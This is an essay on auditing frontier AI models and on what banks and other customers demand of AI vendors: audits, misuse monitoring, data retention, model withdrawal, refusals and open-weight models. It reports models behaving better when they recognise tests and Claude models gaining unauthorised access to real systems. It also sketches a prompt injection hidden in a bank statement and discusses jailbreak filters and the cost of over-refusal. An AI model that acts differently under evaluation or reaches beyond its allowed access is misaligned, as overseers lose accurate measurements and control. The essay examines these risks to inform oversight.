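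Change control is the practice of recording, testing and approving each change to a system. Our bank reruns its test files whenever the lending vendor updates the assistant. Brundage and colleagues similarly want audit findings to lapse when the facts behind them change. Auditors would examine a company's governance once or twice a year, review each major training run or release when it happens, and automatically monitor things that can change overnight, such as filters.

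Accreditation is the least developed of these. National accreditation bodies check the firms that issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, but nobody checks frontier auditors in this way. The proposal calls for an accreditation programme with separate endorsements for specialties, and for an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the US board that oversees the accountants of listed companies. The government would approve this body's standards, and the body could revoke an auditor's accreditation. For now, assessors depend on voluntary rules. Transluce, for example, will report its working conditions using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group.

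### What needs new methods

An accountant can look up when a former employee's account was closed, but no record shows how much a model could help a skilled attacker. Testers have to try to get the model to provide that help. Suppose a model can break into a certain system in one attempt out of 20. A tester who tries once has a 95% chance of seeing it fail, while one who tries 50 times has a 92% chance (1 − 0.95^50) of seeing at least one success. Better instructions might also raise the success rate per attempt. If testers see no successes, they have therefore shown only that the model did not succeed with the methods, tools and time they used.

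Auditors can reduce the uncertainty by testing a version of the model without its usual refusals and giving it the tools a real attacker would have. They can also report how much effort they put into the tests, though there is no agreed standard for how much is enough.

A model that suspects it is being tested is even harder to test. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo trained OpenAI's o3 model not to break rules covertly, and the rate of covert rule-breaking in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model also became more likely to mention in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert rule-breaking rarer. Part of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

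Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks but recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. In 1,000 tests, auditors would see about two cases of misbehaviour instead of 20. Running more tests would make their estimate more precise, but it would still be about ten times too low.

The best remedy at present is to study what the model does in ordinary work, which makes access to internal records very important. Apollo plans to look for attempts at subversion during internal use, and METR will search records from training. Goodfire studies models' internal activity, which might one day reveal that a model has recognised a test even when its written output doesn't show it. None of these methods is mature enough for an auditor to certify that a model is safe.

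### Cost, secrecy and capture

Some developers will object to the cost. For a company of Cohere's size, an AAL-1 audit would take at most 0.25% of a year's revenue, but an AAL-3 programme would be a serious expense every year. Skilled people are scarcer than money, though money may help to train more of them. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. But Accenture also helps businesses deploy AI, so it has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with developers.

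The objection about **secrecy** is that auditors could leak valuable research or instructions for an attack, which is a real danger. METR disclosed two of its own security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key that gave access to public models, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. Developers can limit the damage by having assessors work on company computers in company offices, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, and by splitting the most sensitive material among different people.

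METR's readers know that Anthropic's research has sped up, but secrecy prevents them from checking most of the best evidence. Giving a regulator the full report would help. Brundage and colleagues also propose that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, which has precedents in financial auditing.

**Capture** is the most serious objection. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic socially, and that Anthropic can take away any power METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Commercial ties can be closer still. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion. Several contributors to the audit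 proposal work for organisations that would be hired to do such audits, including METR, Apollo and Transluce.

METR's record partly answers the concern about capture. It has publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate and suggested that the company had missed its own warning threshold, which a captured assessor would be unlikely to do. Transluce is not taking payment from OpenAI for its pilot. But both developers chose their assessors, and the Gujarat trial found that auditors reported more honestly when the companies they inspected did not choose or pay them. Brundage and colleagues' remedies include disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms and a waiting period before anyone moves between a developer and its auditor.

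Gyges is right that a resident bank examiner has power that METR lacks. The examiner works for the government, the bank cannot ask the examiner to leave, and the examiner's agency can order the bank to change its practices. METR can publish a critical report, but Anthropic can end the arrangement. A legislature could change this by making access for auditors a condition of developing or releasing a frontier model, and by having an independent body assign the auditors.

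## Do customers' demands help or hinder protection against catastrophe?

Customers can take their money elsewhere, which gives them a kind of leverage over a developer that outside assessors don't get from criticising it in public. Some of what banks and hospitals demand also protects the public, especially against cyberattacks, because banks are among the most likely victims. Their demands do much less to prevent a biological attack, and some of them, such as complete confidentiality, can make misuse harder to stop.

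### What customers and the public both want

Banks want vendors to keep their data safe, and some of that work also protects the public. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) reports that attackers have misused models with credentials stolen from business customers. If a thief gets the key that our lending vendor uses to reach Claude, the vendor wants to find out quickly because it pays for every request. The public also needs the vendor to find out, because the thief might be using Claude to write malware under the vendor's name.

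Customers' demands overlap less with what is needed to protect model weights. A developer can use the same staff and identity checks to guard its weights and its customers' files, but a customer who is satisfied that its files are safe has little reason to ask about the weights.

Customers also pay for agents that stay within their limits. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. No bank wants such an agent handling its payments. Under the OCC's November framework, examiners consider which actions a bank permits an agent to take and which controls would prevent others. If a developer makes its agents easier to confine so that banks will buy them, those agents also become less likely to break into other organisations' networks.

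Incident notices could help both groups, but vendors define them narrowly. OpenAI promises to tell customers about a personal data breach "without undue delay", but only if the breach affects their own data. A bank could ask for notice of any serious misbehaviour by the model it uses, including harm to outsiders. It might then learn of a fault before it reached the bank's own systems.

### Banks as targets

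Bank supervisors spent much of 2026 warning about attacks that use the most capable models. In May, the Bank of England, the Treasury and the FCA, Britain's conduct regulator, jointly warned that the models' cyber abilities were "already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve", at greater speed and lower cost. They urged firms to fix weaknesses faster, manage the risks from suppliers and open-source software, and consider whether they had suitable insurance, but introduced no new requirements.

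In September, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, called on bank boards and managers to actively help prevent cyber incidents (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman*). US regulators had already suspended some cybersecurity examinations to give banks time to deal with threats the newest AI models had exposed, according to *美联储鲍曼：AI对银行业机遇与风险并存，美联储敦促加强系统安全防护*, a Chinese news report by 鲍 that cites Bloomberg. The suspension lets security staff concentrate on urgent repairs, but it also removes an outside check while the danger is growing.

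In late September and early October, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), citing public reports, describes a Chinese-made hacking tool that ran on a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. According to Anand and colleagues, the security company CrowdStrike said the attacker had probably also used Anthropic's Claude Code. If so, at least one of the tools came from a developer that monitors its models for misuse.

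Anand and colleagues report that by mid-October, US regulators were asking banks whether they used Chinese models and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. This pressure gives banks a strong reason to want developers to stop hackers, but no special reason to ask about biological weapons, which threaten a bank no more than any other business.

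### Treating models as insider risks

In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (2026), argues that companies should guard against their own AI models much as they guard against powerful employees. Like a trusted employee, a model can make mistakes or come under an attacker's control. He says a company should therefore decide for itself what each model may access, record the model's actions in logs that nobody can alter, and make sure an authorised person can stop it mid-task. These controls must be outside the model so that it can't switch them off. Nadella writes that a supplier's assurances "do not relieve us of that responsibility".

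An applicant could hide text in a bank statement that instructs our lending assistant to email other people's files to a stranger. If the bank lets the assistant read only one application at a time and gives it no access to email, the attack fails even if the model acts on the instruction.

This is good advice for a bank, and Microsoft, which sells tools for managing identities and logs, has a commercial interest in giving it. But confining a model inside one bank does not restrict people who run the same model elsewhere. *Treat your AI models as insider risk* (Neely, 2026) cites Google's account of an AI agent that used security fixes to work out how to break into a server and then did so without human help; whoever launched that agent did not want to confine it.

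Nadella also wants companies to tell the people affected when a system fails, and to share the lessons across the industry. This would help outsiders more, since a hospital could learn from a failure at a bank. Nadella deliberately sets aside alignment, the problem of making a model pursue the goals its developers intend.

### Confidentiality and misuse

A developer can detect misuse only if it, or software acting for it, can see how people use its models. Many regulated buyers want zero data retention, but vendors that agree to it still make exceptions. Anthropic may keep such a customer's data where it needs to comply with the law or "combat misuse or harm". It also keeps the results from its safety classifiers, the automated filters that look for dangerous requests.

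In June 2026, Anthropic went much further and began keeping prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days. The policy, set out in *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, applied on every platform that offered those models, even to customers with zero data retention. Anthropic argued that sophisticated attackers spread their work across many sessions and accounts, so a system that checks each request and immediately deletes it will miss the pattern. For example, a request to scan a network for old software looks like routine maintenance, but it looks suspicious if the same account asked how to disable backups the day before.

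Regulated customers objected to Anthropic's data retention requirement, even though many accepted the reasoning behind it. A law firm or hospital may have rules about who can see its files. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that the requirement would have made firms notify their customers and rework contracts. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that Anthropic dropped it in September after these objections.

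Its replacement is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Customers can store the logs in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems still search the logs for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. They send any alert to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to read the data. Eligible customers got zero data retention on the newest models until the system was ready. On November 23, Bonifacic reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (2026) that business customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. The Stack notes that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy in August.

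This compromise is much better than either full retention or none, and it would probably catch the thief with our lending vendor's key. Its main weakness is relying on the customer to act. A large bank has people on duty at night to investigate an alert, but a rural hospital may not. The alert also doesn't help if the customer receiving it is the one misusing the model. Anthropic reduces this danger by deciding which customers are eligible, and its commercial terms require customers to answer reasonable questions about how they use the service.

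Help Net Security points out that Anthropic has also not said how far back the monitoring goes. If it covered 30 days, an attacker who took one step every 40 days would never have two steps in the same window. A longer window would catch more slow attacks, but the customer would have to store more sensitive data.

A bank that gets Claude through a cloud company has to check whose rules apply. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Amazon is responsible for processing data on its Bedrock service, Google is responsible for one of the two versions of Claude it offers, and Anthropic is responsible when customers use Claude through Microsoft's Foundry.

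Private installations, such as Cohere's, are harder to monitor, because only the customer can see how people use the model. A vendor could supply the model with misuse detectors that alert the customer's security team. But the customer could switch the detectors off, and the vendor might never know.

### Withdrawing a model that customers rely on

Our bank wants to keep using the version of the lending assistant it has tested, and to have the service work every day. But if a developer discovers that its model gives real help with a pathogen, the developer may have to withdraw the model within hours.

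Section I.3 of Anthropic's commercial terms lists the grounds on which it may suspend a customer's access, including an attack on the service or a risk to it, a customer's breach of the rules, a legal ban, a material increase in costs, and the loss of a supplier that Anthropic needs. None mentions danger to the public. Anthropic owes nothing for losses caused by such a suspension but must make reasonable efforts to give written notice.

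Suppose Anthropic learns that a trick for getting pathogen instructions out of one of its models is spreading online. It can cut off anyone who uses the trick. To cut off our lending vendor, which has done nothing wrong, Anthropic would have to argue that the trick is an attack on the service, or wait for a government order. It could also end the vendor's contract without giving a reason, but only with 30 days' notice. In practice, Anthropic could probably withdraw the model, because it offers its services "as available" and doesn't promise uninterrupted use. Even if a court disagreed, the liability cap would limit what Anthropic owed.

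A large bank may negotiate stronger promises of continued service, and European rules require a transition period for critical services. These protections make sense when a vendor goes bankrupt or raises its prices, but they could discourage it from quickly withdrawing a dangerous model. The bank and vendor could agree in advance that the vendor may withdraw a model at once if it has evidence of serious danger to the public. In return, the vendor would offer an older model, refund unused fees and show its evidence to the bank's regulator within a few days. The bank should test the older model beforehand so that it is ready to switch.

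Developers stopped some of their work in 2026, but mostly where customers couldn't see it. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. Dario Amodei announced on November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve.

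Only the pause on releases directly affects customers, who have to wait for better models. None of these decisions took away a model banks were already using, so they were much easier commercially than withdrawing one. They are still encouraging, because each delay meant giving competitors time to catch up.

Keeping an old version available can be a safety problem too. If someone finds a new way around the old model's safeguards, the developer may want to retrain it, and our bank would then have to repeat its 2,000 test cases. The developer can often avoid retraining by updating a separate filter. The bank would still need to check that the new filter didn't block ordinary loan documents.

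### Refusals of harmless requests

Customers complain when a model refuses to do legitimate work. A hospital pharmacist may need to know which doses of a drug are lethal, and a bank's security team may need to study malware. A developer that wants to stop weapons research will sometimes block these people by mistake.

Most of the requests that even a very accurate filter blocks will be harmless, because dangerous requests are so rare. Suppose one request in a million seeks real help with a weapon, and a filter catches 99% of those but wrongly blocks one in 1,000 harmless requests. Out of 100 million requests, it blocks 99 dangerous ones and about 100,000 harmless ones. Customers notice the wrongly blocked requests but never hear about the dangerous ones the filter stopped.

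Refusals put commercial pressure on developers to loosen their filters. A buyer can easily compare how often two models refuse its own requests, but it can't compare how many attacks each developer has prevented. Anthropic's terms don't promise that the service will complete every task, so a refusal is unlikely to break the contract, but an annoyed customer can still switch to a competitor.

The pressure can also lead to better filters. In 2025, Anthropic published *Constitutional Classifiers*, a study of filters that cut the success rate of a set of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% while raising refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points. A later version, described in 2026, refused 0.05% of ordinary requests. At those rates, a hospital that sends 100,000 requests a month would go from 380 extra refusals to about 50. The actual figures would depend on the hospital's work, since a toxicology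 department would trigger the filter more often than a billing office.

Developers could also have their models refuse fewer requests from verified specialists. A hospital laboratory might get fuller answers about pathogens if it proved its identity and agreed to monitoring. At present, agreeing to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards doesn't change how a model behaves, so a laboratory that accepts the monitoring still gets the same refusals. Fewer refusals would give customers a reason to accept closer monitoring. But verification would have to be strict, because a stolen laboratory account would then be more valuable to an attacker.

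### Models that customers can download

A company that dislikes a developer's monitoring, refusals or prices can download an open-weight model instead. The company can then keep its data private, decide when to change versions and train the model to refuse less. These are advantages for a bank, but the developer loses nearly all its ability to prevent misuse.

In November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The House Homeland Security Committee found that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb runs modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on US servers, including one in an assistant that handles about 80,000 customer and host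 interactions a day. Neither Airbnb nor the delivery company DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer for the models it used. The chairmen present the companies as examples of a trend, and Bot Mutiny found no accusation of lawbreaking in the parts of the report it reviewed.

The chairmen's most serious evidence concerns hacking. An American developer reported in September that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The developer competes with Zhipu, so it has an interest in this comparison. But the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, judged Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model yet for cyber work. Someone could remove the model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth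 of computing power.

Airbnb's use of Qwen affects catastrophic risk indirectly. If careful developers lose customers to free models with weak safeguards, they have less money for safety work and more reason to relax their own rules. Airbnb's use doesn't itself help a hacker, who could download the model anyway.

The chairmen are also worried about dependence on China. They compare the models to Huawei telecoms equipment. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports their warning that removing the models later could take years and cost taxpayers billions of dollars. Their first set of recommendations is aimed at building an American alternative. That would reduce the dependence, but an attacker could strip the safeguards from an American open-weight model just as easily.

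A bank may be using such a model without knowing it. A company can download a model, modify it, rename it and sell it inside another product. If the model our lending vendor calls its own began as Qwen, the bank's inventory would be wrong, and the bank might give its regulator a false answer about Chinese technology. The bank should require the vendor to name the original model and report any change. It should also ask which safeguards the vendor kept and how it tested them.

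### Who pays to protect strangers?

Economists would expect customers to pay too little for protection against catastrophes, because most of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose a developer could spend $100 million a year on a programme that reduces the expected harm from biological attacks by $1 billion a year. If it has 10,000 business customers, each would have to pay an extra $10,000 a year to fund it. Our bank might expect to suffer one-millionth of the harm, so the programme would be worth only $1,000 a year to the bank. Even if all 10,000 customers had as much at stake and acted together, they would value the programme at $10 million a year, a tenth of its cost.

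The calculation changes if the danger is a wave of cyberattacks on banks. If 1,000 banks would suffer half the harm between them, the same programme is worth $500,000 a year to each. Each would happily pay $10,000, but might still hope that the others would pay instead. This may help explain why large banks spent months working with Anthropic on Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

The usual reply is that someone who represents the public, such as a regulator, can have the protection written into the contract. Regulators could require banks to obtain a developer's test results for dangerous capabilities, and vendors would then have to supply them or lose the business. European rules on audit rights have already changed vendors' contracts in this way. But American bank regulators seem unlikely to impose such a requirement soon. Bowman has said the Federal Reserve should not intervene excessively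 in how banks handle AI, and the OCC's framework creates no new requirements. Bank regulators also exist mainly to protect banks and their customers, so they might need new powers to protect everyone else.

Insurers have a different incentive from banks, because a company that insures 500 banks against cyberattacks would lose far more from a dangerous model than any one of them. The insurer could charge banks less if their suppliers monitor for misuse. This would do little to prevent biological attacks, which a bank's cyber policy is unlikely to cover.

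Governments are the most promising buyers to press for protection against catastrophe, because they would have to pay for much of the response to one. A health department could require any company bidding for an AI contract to supply results of biological and cyber tests on the exact model it is offering, name the outside assessors, and report serious incidents even when the department's own data is safe. A developer would have to run the tests only once, and its other customers would benefit too. The department would need specialists to judge the results.

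The House chairmen want to use procurement for a narrower purpose, to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. A rule based on origin is simple to write, but it would exclude a harmless Chinese translation model and accept an American model that could help a hacker. A rule based on test results would address the danger more directly.

No bank, hospital or government appears to have published a tender or contract that requires evidence about catastrophic risk. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards comes closest, since it looks for biological as well as cyber misuse and large banks helped design it. But it alerts a bank to suspicious activity in the bank's own accounts. The bank would still have to ask for the developer's test results to find out what the model could help a stranger do.
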